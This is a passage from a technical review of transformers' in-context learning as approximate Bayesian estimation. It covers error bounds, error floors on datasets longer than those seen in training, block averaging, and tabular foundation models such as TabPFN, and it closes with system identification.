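Ma and colleagues apply the bound to functions of d inputs with different degrees of smoothness β. They prove that a suitable transformer reaches an error of order

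n^(−2β/(2β + d))

without being told β, and that no estimator could improve on this rate even with full knowledge of the test distribution. If the functions depend on only r directions of the input, r replaces d. With β = 2 and d = 5, a hundred times as many examples reduce the bound by a factor of about 8, or about 40 if only one direction matters. The theorem doesn't specify how large the transformer must be, and the necessary size and amount of training data may grow with both n and the shift.

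The experiment used a 24-layer transformer, 30 examples per task and functions that depended on one direction of a five-dimensional input. Some of the random coefficients that defined each function ranged from −1 to 1 in training. Restricting them to between 0 and 1 at test time changed the error little, and smoother functions still had lower errors. This shift stays within the support of the prior, but halving the range of one coefficient doubles χ² + 1, so halving the ranges of ten independent coefficients would raise it to 1,024.

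For a single task from a continuous prior, χ² is infinite and the bound is useless. Cannella and colleagues avoid this by comparing distributions of datasets instead of tasks, since different distributions of rates can produce the same counts. The cost is still high. If ε is the network's root-mean-square distance from the Bayes estimator in training, their bound on the regret for a particular G₀ contains the term

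ε · exp(c log²n / log log n).

The exponential grows faster than any power of n, so this term stays below 1/n only if the network's training gap shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

Their proof also requires an enormous number of training datasets, exp(C log²n / log log n), which equals n raised to the power C log n / log log n. Even with C = 1, the power is about 3.4 for 512 counts and 5.3 for a million. One reason is that the proof uses a lookup table instead of a transformer. For each dataset, the table averages the true rates from training datasets with exactly the same counts, in any order, so the training data must include nearly every relevant combination of counts. A transformer can generalise between similar datasets and may need far fewer of them, but Cannella and colleagues leave a better bound to future work.

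Naim and colleagues' networks failed on lines with larger coefficients, which shows that a trained network does not always approximate the Bayes estimator closely. The training slopes and intercepts came from a normal prior, which gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of values, so the Bayes estimator would have recovered these lines. The networks had failed to learn that estimator on data that training rarely produced.

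### Which errors can more training remove?

Wakayama and Suzuki split a network's error into the Bayes gap, which is the network's distance from the Bayes estimator, and the posterior variance. More training can reduce the Bayes gap, but the posterior variance falls only when the context contains more examples.

They bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives equal attention to every example. With N training sequences of p examples each, and a suitable network size, the bound is of order

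(pN)^(−2α/(d + 1 + 2α)) + 1/N,

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and α, at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayes estimator depends on the data. With one input and α = 1, a hundred times as much data reduces the leading term tenfold. With 20 inputs, the same reduction takes about 300 billion times as much data. This is an upper bound under a weak smoothness condition, so it doesn't mean that real networks need so much data for linear regression.

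For a mixture of function families, Wakayama and Suzuki also show that the extra error from not knowing the right family falls exponentially with the number of examples, if each example gives enough evidence against the wrong families. The remaining uncertainty is at most the lowest worst-case error any estimator can achieve on the true family. They tested this with a GPT-2-style transformer trained on linear and nonlinear functions, for which they could compute the exact Bayes predictions. After enough training, the transformer closely matched those predictions. Within a few examples, its error approached that of a Bayes estimator given the correct family from the start.

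In the same experiments, a formula that combined N and p explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas that used only one of them explained at most 3%. Training on longer sequences and training on more sequences both helped the network learn the Bayes estimator.

The split also separates two effects of changing the inputs. New inputs may carry less information about the task, which affects every method, and they may increase the Bayes gap, which is specific to a trained network. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap changes by at most the distance between the training and test data times a constant that grows with the network's sensitivity to its inputs. A network whose predictions change sharply outside the training data can therefore fail badly, as Hill and colleagues' transformers did on inputs from an unfamiliar subspace.

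### Approaching maximum likelihood

In large samples, the natural benchmark for a general estimator is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter that makes the observed data most probable. In standard models with a fixed number of parameters, it is asymptotically efficient: its large-sample variance is the smallest any well-behaved estimator can achieve. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood is ordinary least squares (OLS).

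Li and Yang prove that a network trained on simulated tasks can reach this benchmark. Averaged over the training tasks, the squared difference between the Bayes and maximum likelihood estimates is at most of order 1/n², while the squared error of maximum likelihood is of order 1/n. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the two estimates differ by the sample mean divided by n + 1. This difference shrinks faster than the standard error, which is proportional to 1/√n.

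Their network has no attention layers. It converts each observation into a list of numbers, averages the lists and computes a first estimate. It then processes the observations again together with this estimate, averages the results and adds a correction to the estimate. This follows a classical statistical method of starting from a rough estimate based on averages and improving it with a step towards higher likelihood. One correction is enough for the proof, but the experiments used twelve.

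The structure also greatly reduces the training that the theory requires. For a fixed number of parameters, the network size and the number of training tasks need to grow only as a power of n. In especially smooth models, the number of tasks can grow almost in proportion to n. These requirements are lower than in the Poisson theorem partly because Li and Yang prove less about the trained network. They guarantee its accuracy only on average over the training distribution, so they don't have to rule out large errors in regions with little prior weight. They prove accuracy at each fixed parameter in the interior of the allowed range only for a network whose weights they constructed by hand.

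In experiments on logistic regression with five coefficients, the trained network had a mean squared error about 32% lower than that of maximum likelihood with 250 observations. The test tasks came from the training distribution, so the network could have reduced its error by using what it had learned about which coefficients were likely. When Li and Yang tuned the penalties of lasso and ridge regression on tasks from that distribution, those methods also became more accurate, which supports this explanation.

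The advantage disappeared with larger samples. Li and Yang tested sample sizes from 250 to 8,000 and networks with 10,000 to 100,000 weights. In both linear and logistic regression, even the largest networks' error rose relative to that of maximum likelihood as the sample size increased, and eventually exceeded it.

A network can beat maximum likelihood on small samples and do worse on large ones, even if its prior still helps. Suppose that with 250 observations, the prior reduces the error by 33% relative to maximum likelihood, and the network's own inaccuracy adds back 1%. With 8,000 observations, the error of maximum likelihood is 32 times smaller. The prior's benefit is now only about 1% of that error, but the network's inaccuracy, if its absolute size has not changed, is 32% of it. The network is then about 31% worse than maximum likelihood.

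In the experiments, the distance between the network's estimates and maximum likelihood shrank as the sample size n grew, but more slowly than the error of maximum likelihood. Larger networks came closer at every sample size. More training tasks also helped in logistic regression, though much less when the number of training steps stayed the same. A network can therefore perform poorly relative to maximum likelihood in large samples because it is too small or has trained too little, even when the prior is suitable.

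Li and Yang also tried the method on real astronomical data, where the logistic model might be wrong. They trained networks on simulated tasks, calibrated them on part of the data and tested them on samples of 500 and 1,000 records from the rest. They measured error against the maximum likelihood fit to all the remaining records. The networks had lower mean squared errors than maximum likelihood, lasso and ridge regression on the same samples. Their advantage over maximum likelihood was smaller with 1,000 records, as expected if it came from the prior.

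### Truths outside the prior

None of these guarantees apply when the prior puts no weight near the true distribution. In the Poisson problem, suppose A = 50 but every driver has a rate of 60. The Bayes estimator under the training prior averages rates between 0 and 50, so each estimate is at least 10 too low and the regret is at least 100, however many drivers there are. The posterior still concentrates as data accumulate, but on a wrong distribution.

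Cannella and colleagues prove a similar result for distributions with no upper limit, provided that the probability of large rates falls at least exponentially and the speed of the fall is known. The training interval then grows in proportion to log n, and the regret is at most of order log⁴n / n.

A trained network can also outperform a general method because its training tasks exclude some truths. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, study two groups of points in d dimensions whose centres lie in opposite directions from the origin, each at distance R. In every training task, the line between the centres lies in the same k-dimensional subspace. They prove that a linear attention model trained on enough such tasks needs about k/R⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to classify points from a new task accurately. A method that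 has only the new task's examples needs about d/R⁴, which is roughly 100 times as many when d = 1,000 and k = 10.

In Magen and Vardi's theorem, the distance R may differ between training and testing, but the new centres must lie in the same subspace. A model can ignore the other 990 dimensions, and so need fewer examples, only if those dimensions contain no signal. Ma and colleagues likewise restrict their guarantee to test tasks within the support of the training prior, and suggest further training for applications outside it. Goddard and colleagues' networks succeeded on parts of the sphere that had no weight in training, but the Bayes estimator fails there, so posterior contraction cannot explain their success.

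## Does the model keep improving with more data than it was trained on?

With a broad enough prior and enough data, a Bayes estimator converges to the true parameter. But a trained network may stop following the Bayes formula on datasets larger than any it was trained on. Its estimates may then keep improving, stop improving or get worse.

An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true parameter as the sample grows. The sample mean of n observations with variance 1 has an expected squared error of 1/n, so 100 times as much data reduces that error by a factor of 100. A test of a network's consistency can use parameters and observations like those in training and increase only the number of observations. A network that multiplies every sample mean by 0.8, for example, would fail the test because its estimates converge to 80% of the true mean.

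### One training size or many

Garg and colleagues' networks, like most trained on regression tasks, predict after every example in the context. Such a network has to be accurate at every sample size up to the training maximum, so it must learn how the best estimate changes as examples accumulate. In the mean-estimation example, the right multiplier for the sample mean rises from 0.5 after one observation to 0.9 after nine.

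Other researchers, including Li and Yang, as well as Cannella and colleagues, train each network on datasets of a single size n. A fixed multiplier is then a perfect solution for estimating a mean, so training doesn't require the network to learn that the right multiplier depends on n.

Neither kind of training includes datasets larger than the maximum size, and some of the theory doesn't cover them either. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) bounds the error of a model trained on contexts of N examples and tested on k examples, but only for k up to N.

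A transformer's ability to use inputs longer than those it was trained on depends partly on how it represents position. Attention alone ignores the order of its inputs, so most transformers add position encodings. GPT-2, the design behind many of the regression experiments, learns a separate vector for each position. If the training inputs have only 40 positions, the vector for position 41 either doesn't exist or still has its random starting value. Relative encodings avoid this problem because they depend only on the distance between two positions.

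Removing position encodings lets a transformer accept longer inputs but doesn't guarantee good answers. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tests state tracking, in which a model works out the state that results from a series of operations. A GPT-2-style transformer without position encodings, trained on sequences of up to 20 steps, was 99% accurate at 20 steps, 87% at 22 and 24% at 24. At 30 steps it was always wrong, while an LSTM made no errors.

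State tracking depends on order, and one mistake can make every later state wrong. Independent observations have no meaningful order, so researchers can drop both the position encodings and the mask that hides later positions. The mask also reveals position, because the first observation can attend only to itself, the second only to itself and the first, and so on. Without either, the network accepts a dataset of any size.

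### Trained on 512 counts, tested on 2,048

In *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025) tested networks of this kind on the Poisson problem of estimating drivers' accident rates. Counts from more drivers help only by showing how the rates are distributed. An estimator that ignores the other drivers and returns each driver's own count had a regret of about 14.8 at every sample size.

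The two main networks had 18 and 24 layers but only about 25,600 weights each. Every training dataset contained 512 counts. The researchers tested the networks on 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 counts, using 4,096 rate distributions generated by one of the methods used to generate the training data. Both networks' regret fell as the datasets grew, including at the two sizes larger than the training datasets.

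The regret also fell with sample size on an unseen distribution, the one on the interval from 0 to 50 that maximizes the error of the ideal Bayes estimate. On this distribution and on random distributions over a fixed grid of rates, the networks' regret was comparable to that of nonparametric maximum likelihood, the classical search method that Cannella and colleagues also used for comparison.

The networks learned something that worked on datasets four times the training size, but nonparametric maximum likelihood, a general method, gained more from the extra data.

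The architecture does not force this result. Teh and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single encoding layer can approximate Robbins' estimator, a classical formula from the 1950s, as closely as desired for counts up to a chosen limit. If N(x) is the number of drivers with x accidents, the formula is

estimate = (x + 1) N(x + 1) / N(x).

Suppose 40 drivers had two accidents and 20 had three. The estimate for a driver with two accidents is 3 × 20/40 = 1.5. In the construction, the encoding layer computes the fraction N(x) / (N(x) + (x + 1) N(x + 1)), which is 40/100 = 0.4. The last part of the network turns the fraction t into 1/t − 1, which is again 1.5. Doubling how often every count occurs in the dataset leaves the fraction unchanged, so the construction works at any sample size.

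Linear probes recovered both the frequency N(x) and the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of x less well from later layers of the trained networks than from earlier ones. The researchers conclude that the networks compute neither classical estimator. The probes alone are modest evidence for this, because a network could use a quantity in an early layer and then discard it.

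### Why the network doesn't know the sample size

Cannella and colleagues attribute the weaker gains from longer datasets to the way attention averages its inputs. Softmax weights add up to one, so entering a dataset of 512 counts twice, as a dataset of 1,024, leaves every average unchanged. The rest of the network processes each position separately, so the estimates don't change either. Without position encodings or a mask, the estimate for a driver can depend only on that driver's own count and the proportions of the different counts in the dataset.

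Many general estimators also depend only on proportions, including the sample mean, nonparametric maximum likelihood, Robbins' formula, and ordinary least squares, which can be written as (XᵀX/n)⁻¹(Xᵀy/n). None of them requires knowing n, so a network that had learned one could apply it unchanged to a larger dataset.

A Bayes estimator does need n, because 1,024 observations outweigh the prior more than 512 observations with the same proportions. The posterior can be written as

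posterior ∝ prior × exp(n × average log-likelihood),

where the average log-likelihood depends only on the proportions. A network trained at a single size can treat n as a constant. When it later receives a dataset of size m, it computes the average over all m observations but still multiplies by n. This is equivalent to

prior × (likelihood)^(n/m),

which statisticians call a fractional posterior. The network gives the dataset of m observations the weight of only n.

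For example, suppose the training list contains two equally common distributions of rates, and each count raises the log odds of the true one by 0.01 on average. With 512 counts, the odds in favour of the true distribution are typically about 170 to 1. With 2,048 counts, they should rise to nearly 800 million to 1, but a network trained on datasets of 512 counts would still put them at about 170 to 1. The extra counts still help the network in one way, because the average log-likelihood varies less from dataset to dataset.

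Cannella and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of this estimator for test sizes m ≥ n. Under their broad training prior, the bound holds for every distribution of rates on the allowed interval. Up to logarithmic factors, it is of order 1/n, whereas an estimator trained at size m would have a bound of order 1/m. They assume that the formula learned at size n still applies at size m. Training cannot fully ensure this, because a proportion such as 1/2,048 never occurs in a dataset of 512.

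### A worked example of the floor

An upper bound cannot prove that the error stops falling, but the problem of estimating a mean shows that it can. Take a standard normal prior, noise of variance 1 and a network that has perfectly learned the Bayes rule for ten observations. It multiplies the sample mean by 10/11. If it then receives 1,000 observations with a sample mean of 5, the fractional posterior has an exponent of 10/1,000, and the estimate is

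10/(10 + 1) × 5 = 4.545.

The correct Bayes estimate is 1,000/1,001 × 5 = 4.995. The network has seen a hundred times as much data as in training, but it still pulls its estimate towards zero as if it had seen ten observations.

For a true mean μ, the network's expected squared error with m observations is

(μ/11)² + (10/11)²/m.

The second term goes to zero as m grows, but the first remains. The table gives the error averaged over the prior.

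| Observations at test | Network trained at n = 10 | Correct Bayes estimate | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0909 | 0.1000 |
| 20 | 0.0496 | 0.0476 | 0.0500 |
| 100 | 0.0165 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Unlimited | 0.0083 | 0 | 0 |

The network does better than the sample mean, a general estimator, up to 20 observations, equals it at 21 and does worse after that. In this example, a network with training size n equals the sample mean at 2n + 1 observations. The same effect could explain why nonparametric maximum likelihood gained more than the transformers in the experiments of Teh and colleagues.

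The floor is much higher for unusual parameters. At μ = 5 it is about 0.21, about 200 times the error of the sample mean with 1,000 observations. The floor falls roughly as 1/n² with the training size n, because it is the square of the remaining bias, μ/(n + 1). The theorem's bound for the Poisson problem falls only as 1/n, so the actual floor for that problem could be lower than the bound.

Smaller datasets cause the opposite error. With two observations, the correct multiplier is 2/3, but the network still uses 10/11, which gives the data too much weight. Its average error is 0.42, compared with 0.33 for the Bayes estimate.

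### Do trained transformers behave this way?

To test the prediction, Cannella and colleagues used the networks they had trained on short lists of distributions, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. They trained networks at several sample sizes n and tested each at several sample sizes m. For each pair of sizes, they raised the likelihood to various powers and compared the resulting estimates with the network's outputs. The estimates were closest to the outputs when the power was close to n/m, and at that power the difference was very small.

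This is stronger evidence than a curve that flattens, because a network can stop improving for many reasons, while the theory predicted the best power from the two sample sizes alone. The result also helps identify what these networks learned. Their outputs matched a Bayes estimator under the training prior, with the training sample size built in. A general method such as nonparametric maximum likelihood would have made full use of the extra data.

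Like the earlier comparison with the exact Bayes estimator, this test covers only short lists and does not include the broad training prior. For that prior, Cannella and colleagues measured only regret. Regret kept falling on datasets of more than 512 counts, but showed signs of levelling off on the largest ones.

### Linear attention has the same floor

In regression, the same behaviour follows from the formula for a single layer of linear attention. Such a layer keeps a fraction s/(s + q) of its rough estimate of w in each direction, where s is the variance of the training tasks and q that of the estimate's random error at the training context length. At a new length, the variance of the random error changes to some other value q′, but the fraction does not. With unlimited training data, the expected squared error in each direction is therefore

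s (q/(s + q))² + q′ (s/(s + q))².

When s = 1 and the training contexts have two noise-free examples per dimension, q is about 0.5. The error is 0.33 at the training length and 0.13 with ten times as many examples, and more examples cannot reduce it below 0.11. A layer trained at the longer length would have an error of about 0.05.

Letey and colleagues derive the general result, which also covers limited training data. In their formula, the test length affects only one term, and a longer test context always lowers the error. So this layer can stop benefiting from more data, but extra examples from the same distribution never make it worse on average. Lu and colleagues had already shown that longer training contexts, in contrast, do not always help.

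### Counting transitions in longer sequences

A network can also learn a rule that makes little use of a prior. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on random sequences with three possible states, where each state's probabilities depended on the previous two states. Each of the 9,000 training sequences was 100 states long and had its own table of probabilities. The network learned to predict only the next state.

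The network's first layer uses relative positions and looks back at most three steps. After training, the network works like the induction head in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, except that it matches pairs of states instead of single states. It therefore counts transitions, and this rule applies to sequences of any length.

Chen and colleagues tested the network on sequences of 10 to 1,000 states. They also made the next state less predictable than in training, so both the length and the prior changed. The loss generally fell as the sequences got longer. In the least predictable case, it rose slightly just above the training length and then fell again.

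The falling loss shows that the network used the additional data, but it doesn't show that the network used them fully. The last layer gives each matching position a weight of eᵃ and every other position a weight of 1, where a is a number learned in training. If all nine pairs of states are equally common, the matching positions receive a share of

eᵃ / (eᵃ + 8)

of the total weight. For a = 5 this is about 95%, and the other 5% comes from positions that have nothing to do with the current pair. A longer sequence does not change these shares, so some error would remain however much data the network received. Only an infinite value of a gives the exact counting rule.

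The test is also easy in some respects. The architecture includes separate parts for copying, selecting and matching states, and the researchers trained these parts one after another. A standard transformer would have to learn this structure on its own.

### When more data make the answer worse

Some recurrent networks, which keep a fixed-size summary and update it after each example, get worse when the context is much longer than in training. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) trained several recurrent networks on simulated classification tasks with at most 1,000 rows. On new simulated tasks, all of these networks got worse when the context exceeded about two to four times the training length, while models that ignored the order of the examples remained stable.

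The researchers found that a suitable summary of the same size could handle the longer contexts, so the problem lay in how the networks updated their summary. In deeper layers, the summary drifted as more examples arrived. They also found that the learned update rates in DeltaNet, the recurrent network that otherwise did best, had overfitted to the training length.

The simplest version of DeltaNet's update shows why the rate matters. To estimate a mean, it changes the current estimate m after each observation x to

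m + β(x − m).

Setting β to 1/t at step t makes the estimate exactly the sample mean. If β stays at 0.02, old observations gradually lose their weight in the estimate, and its variance never falls below β/(2 − β) = 0.0101, the variance of a sample mean of 99 observations. A constant rate can therefore work well for contexts of about a hundred examples but waste most of the data in longer ones.

A constant update rate explains why such an estimate would stop improving, but the drift is a more likely reason that it gets worse. Schnurr and colleagues made DeltaNet more stable on long contexts by adding a schedule that reduces the update rate over time. Processing the examples in both directions, a common remedy, at best delayed the problem.

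### Averaging over blocks

Li and Yang propose a way to use a network on larger datasets without retraining it. Their network averages over the observations, so it accepts a dataset of any size, but they warn that it may lose accuracy on datasets much larger than those in training. They therefore split a dataset of n observations into J blocks of the training size n₀, apply the network to each block and average the J estimates.

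Averaging reduces the random error of the estimates but not their bias, the part of the error that all the blocks share. In Li and Yang's setting, the bias of a block estimate is of order 1/n₀, while the standard error of the best estimate from the full dataset is of order 1/√n. The ratio between the two is therefore of order

√n / n₀.

This ratio goes to zero only if n grows more slowly than n₀². If it does, and the network is accurate enough, Li and Yang prove that the block average becomes as good as maximum likelihood on the full dataset. A network trained on 1,000 observations could handle 10,000 fairly well, since the ratio would be of order 0.1. With a million observations, the bias would be about as large as the standard error.

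The network's errors impose a similar limit. For a given task, its average error is the same on every block, so averaging doesn't remove it. Training therefore has to make the network as accurate as the full dataset requires. The number of training tasks that Li and Yang give as sufficient is the same as for training at size n, although each task contains only n₀ observations.

A test of the method used logistic regression with blocks of 250 to 2,000 observations. As the number of blocks grew, the average of the networks' block estimates generally moved further from the full-sample maximum likelihood estimate, relative to that estimate's own error. With few blocks, the larger networks' mean squared distance from the full-sample estimate was smaller than that estimate's mean squared error, but with n₀ blocks of n₀ observations each, it was larger for every network. The same happened when maximum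 likelihood estimates from the blocks were averaged, so this limit isn't specific to neural networks. Measured against the true parameter, the error of both averages levelled off while that of full-sample maximum likelihood continued to fall.

Block averaging protects against unpredictable behaviour at unfamiliar dataset sizes, but it doesn't reduce the pull of the prior, so the error floor remains. In the example of estimating a mean, with 100 blocks of ten observations, the network multiplies each block's mean by 10/11. If the overall mean is 5, the average of the 100 estimates is again 4.545, the same as the network would return for all 1,000 observations at once.

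Training one network on datasets of many sizes might lower the floor, and Li and Yang suggest this as future work. A network that only takes averages would also need the number of observations, n, as an input, because n can't be determined from the averages alone.

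## Do pretrained models for real tables and dynamical systems show the same limits?

Most of the networks described so far were small research models that solved simulated problems. Similar networks now make predictions from real tables, such as patient records or sales data. The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. Its developers train it on millions of artificial tables, generated by a program that randomly chooses how the columns in each table depend on one another. The network receives the values of one column, the target, for only some rows and learns to fill in the rest. Given a real table, the trained network predicts the missing targets in a single pass. TabICL, a rival model, works the same way.

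For a model pretrained on synthetic tables, each table is a task, its labelled rows are the examples, and the program that generates the training tables defines the prior. No real table comes from that program, so every real use involves a shift from training. Because the rule behind a real table is unknown, researchers can't measure the size of this shift or compare the network's estimate with a true parameter. Instead, they hide some of the known targets and check whether the network predicts them better than other methods do.

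By this measure, the models have improved quickly. The first TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while the version in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. Its competitors include TabICLv2, Google's TabFM and NVIDIA's Kumo Tabular. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, such models now predict better than gradient-boosted decision trees, the usual choice for decades. In Prior Labs' own tests, TabPFN-3.5 leads TabFM by 84 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which on the usual version of that scale means doing better on about 62% of datasets.

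TabArena's test rows come from the same source as its labelled rows. Another benchmark, BeyondArena, adds harder cases where the test rows come from a later period or a new group, such as a hospital missing from the labelled rows. In these cases, and on very large tables, TabPFN-3.5 still does worse than carefully tuned multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple neural networks trained separately on each table. But on tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best competitors even in the harder cases. The tables with later test rows also tend to be large, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the later period and how much from the size.

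In the regression experiments, Naim and colleagues' transformers failed when the targets were much larger than in training. This problem hardly arises with tables, because the designers and users of tabular models handle differences in scale before the network makes a prediction. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) rescaled the targets to a standard size before giving them to TabPFN and TabICL, then converted the predictions back. TabPFN-3.5 also computes where each value ranks within its column, and taking the column's logarithm doesn't change these ranks. Good results on real tables therefore don't show that the network learned to handle targets of any size.

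### Do larger tables keep helping?

In *Chunked TabPFN*, Sergazinov and Yin (2025) tested an older version, TabPFN v2, on tables larger than its training limit of 10,000 rows. They computed attention in blocks to save memory, which leaves the result unchanged apart from rounding. Across 15 datasets, the average classification score kept rising up to 100,000 rows, but the average regression error stopped falling at about 20,000. About half the datasets gained clearly from the extra rows, and the others stayed flat. On the flat datasets, the network may have stopped making full use of new rows, which would be consistent with the floor predicted for samples longer than those in training, or the extra rows may have added little information.

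Rubachev and colleagues separated the effect of dataset size from other differences between datasets by taking eight real prediction problems and varying only the number of labelled rows, from 10,000 to about ten million. The test rows stayed the same, and in seven of the problems they came from a later period than the labelled ones. They tested the pretrained tabular models on up to about a million rows, the current limit.

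On many problems these models kept improving as the number of rows grew, in some cases up to a million. Kumo Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 improved more consistently than the older TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. On three problems, involving financial markets, cooking times and flight delays, some models' error levelled off or rose again.

TabPFN-3.5 gained more consistently from extra rows than TabPFN-3, and the maximum table size can't explain the difference because both accept a million rows. The newer version has about four times as many weights, a new way of encoding values and a revised prior, but no experiment has separated the effects of these changes. More weights and more training tables don't always increase the gain from extra rows. Kumo's larger versions did not consistently gain more than its smaller ones, even though the largest trained on 137 million artificial tables and the smallest on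 35 million.

To study the reversals, Rubachev and colleagues made the shift stronger. In the flight-delay problem, they took the ordinary labelled rows only from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and the test flights from 2024. They also gave TabPFN-3.5 between 5,000 and 40,000 labelled rows from 2023, closer in time to the test flights. The 2023 rows helped a lot, but adding more 2020 rows eventually made the predictions worse. The same happened on two other problems.

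Adding data can make an estimate worse. Suppose 10% of flights were late in 2020 and 20% are late now, and an estimator of the current rate treats all rows as equally relevant. With 5,000 rows from each period, it estimates 15%. With 95,000 rows from 2020 and the same 5,000 recent ones, it estimates 10.5%. A Bayes estimator would behave this way if its prior ruled out any change over time, and its posterior would narrow around the wrong rate as old rows accumulated.

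An MLP generally remained stable or improved as the number of old rows grew, when the researchers used the recent rows to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. In a related experiment, they made these choices using rows that resembled the training data, and more data made the MLP's predictions worse too on several problems. In-context learning is therefore not the only method with this weakness. But MLP users can correct for it with a few recent rows, whereas current tabular models have no built-in way to treat some labelled rows as a guide to the others.

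### How broad must the training data be?

Designers of tabular models have generally assumed that a network needs very varied training data to work on users' tables. Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*, tested this assumption by training each network on one real table. At each step, they chose a random column as the target and a random subset of the others as inputs. A table with k columns provides k × 2^(k−1) possible tasks, which is about 1,000 for eight columns and about 800 trillion for 45.

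They trained 88 networks in this way and tested each on 107 other datasets. The most useful training table described colleges and had only 7,063 rows and 45 columns. The network trained on it averaged an AUC of 0.916 on the classification datasets, about as good as a random forest fitted directly to each dataset. (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by class, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.) The network trained on a table of poker hands, which had over a million rows but only 11 columns, averaged 0.706. Even a network trained only on images of handwritten digits, with each pixel as a column, did well at predicting Californian house prices.

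The number of columns seems to matter because it determines the number of tasks. On the same table, networks trained on five tasks did barely better than guessing, while those trained on tens of thousands did well. Raventós and colleagues found a similar change when they increased the number of weight vectors in regression. The number of tasks is not a complete explanation, since one table with 260 columns gave an AUC of only 0.765.

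These results are good evidence that the training data need not resemble the test tables in subject matter, because networks did no better on datasets from the field of their training table than on others. They are weaker evidence that a broad prior is unnecessary, because the tasks from a single table can differ greatly. The networks also used a built-in step at test time that selects labelled rows similar to the new one, which would be useful on many tables even without any training.

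Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) expanded the training data to 1,732 real tables in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*. When they kept only the 607 tables with at least 30 columns, the share of variance that the network explained on regression datasets fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Tables with few columns therefore still add something useful, although they are usually poor training data on their own. Training on a broader set of tables improves the result, even though a network can do without much of that breadth.

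Shaheen and colleagues also propose that the networks learn to find labelled rows that resemble the new row and combine their targets, much as nearest-neighbour methods do. They argue that Bayesian estimation doesn't explain the transfer, because a prior fitted to one table can't cover unrelated ones.

In one test of this idea, every new row had an exact copy, with its label, among the labelled rows. Single-table networks that were better at recovering these labels were also better on ordinary datasets (correlation 0.89). Another experiment constrained attention to a symmetric measure of similarity between rows, making it more like a nearest-neighbour method. This raised the AUC of networks trained on three poor tables by an average of 0.11 but made almost no difference to a network trained on the full collection.

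The correlation is modest evidence, because any network that uses its context well should do well on both measures. The experiment with attention shows more directly that a simple similarity rule is enough for good performance. But neither result rules out Bayesian estimation. Ridge regression is a Bayes estimator, and it also predicts with a weighted sum of the observed targets, with weights that depend on the inputs. For a posterior to concentrate near the truth, the prior needs only to put some weight there, and tasks made from pixels may resemble tasks made from house prices more than their subjects suggest.

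Shaheen and colleagues accept that networks trained on broader data may approximate Bayesian inference. They trained all their networks on real tables, so their results may not apply to models like TabPFN that are trained on artificial ones. They also cite a 2026 study by Klötergens and colleagues, which found that current tabular models make predictions that no single joint distribution over a table's columns could produce. These models therefore can't be doing exact Bayesian inference under one prior, though they could still approximate it.

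The retrieval account would also imply a limit because, as in the earlier comparison with OLS, a network that only averaged observed targets would fail to follow a trend beyond the data.

### Could overlap with the benchmarks explain the scores?

The single-table networks' benchmark scores can't be explained by training on the test data. Ma and colleagues made sure that no dataset appeared in both training and testing, and a table of handwritten digits, for example, contains no house prices to memorise. Shaheen and colleagues likewise excluded all three of their test collections from the 1,732 training tables. They also removed about 200 exact duplicates from the training tables, which made no difference to the results. Repeated training tables therefore did little harm or good, but this doesn't test whether altered copies of the test tables remained in the training data.

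A model trained only on artificial tables can't memorise a benchmark's rows, but its designers can still adapt the prior to the benchmark. Prior Labs changed the prior for TabPFN-3.5 to produce more realistic tables with many columns, categories with many possible values, and test rows from new groups. BeyondArena reports separate scores for these kinds of table, and TabPFN-3.5 improved on all of them. The change makes sense if users have such tables, but it makes the benchmark weaker evidence about kinds of data the designers did not anticipate. The data-scaling study is better evidence on this point because outside researchers ran it and prepared four of the eight problems themselves.

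### Identifying dynamical systems

In system identification, engineers use a record of past inputs and outputs to predict how a machine or chemical plant will respond to a new control signal. *In-Context Learning for System Identification* (Rufolo, Piga and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to do this on simulated Wiener–Hammerstein systems. Each of these systems passes a signal through a linear filter, then a fixed nonlinear curve, then another linear filter.

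Attention takes a lot of computation on long records, so the researchers compared two ways of handling them. One transformer trained on records of 16,000 time steps and first compressed each stretch of 40 steps into a single vector. The other trained on records of 400 steps. At test time, it made a prediction from each 400-step window of a longer record, and the researchers averaged these predictions, giving more weight to those with less estimated uncertainty. On new systems of the same type as those in training, averaging gave the lower error, 0.038 compared with 0.048. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the windows share, and the same is true of Li and Yang's block averages.

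The approach also worked on three benchmarks with measurements from real equipment. One of them, a pair of water tanks that can overflow, does not have the Wiener–Hammerstein structure. The transformer's error there was 0.429, compared with 0.421 and 0.452 for two neural networks trained on the tank data and 0.697 for a linear model.

A simulated chemical reactor was much harder. The transformer had not been trained on this type of system, and the input jumped randomly between two values, whereas the training inputs had been sums of sine waves. The transformer's error was 1.249. Always predicting the average output would have given an error of about 1, because the output had a standard deviation of 1.

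Rufolo and colleagues briefly trained the transformer further on its original type of system, but with the new type of input, and its error on the reactor fell to 0.242. Using simulated reactors for this extra training instead reduced the error to 0.115, close to the noise level of 0.1. Most of the original error therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs rather than the unfamiliar system. Hill and colleagues had found a similar weakness in regression. In both cases the network had learned a method that worked only for certain inputs, and extending it required new training.

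### More training can make unfamiliar inputs harder

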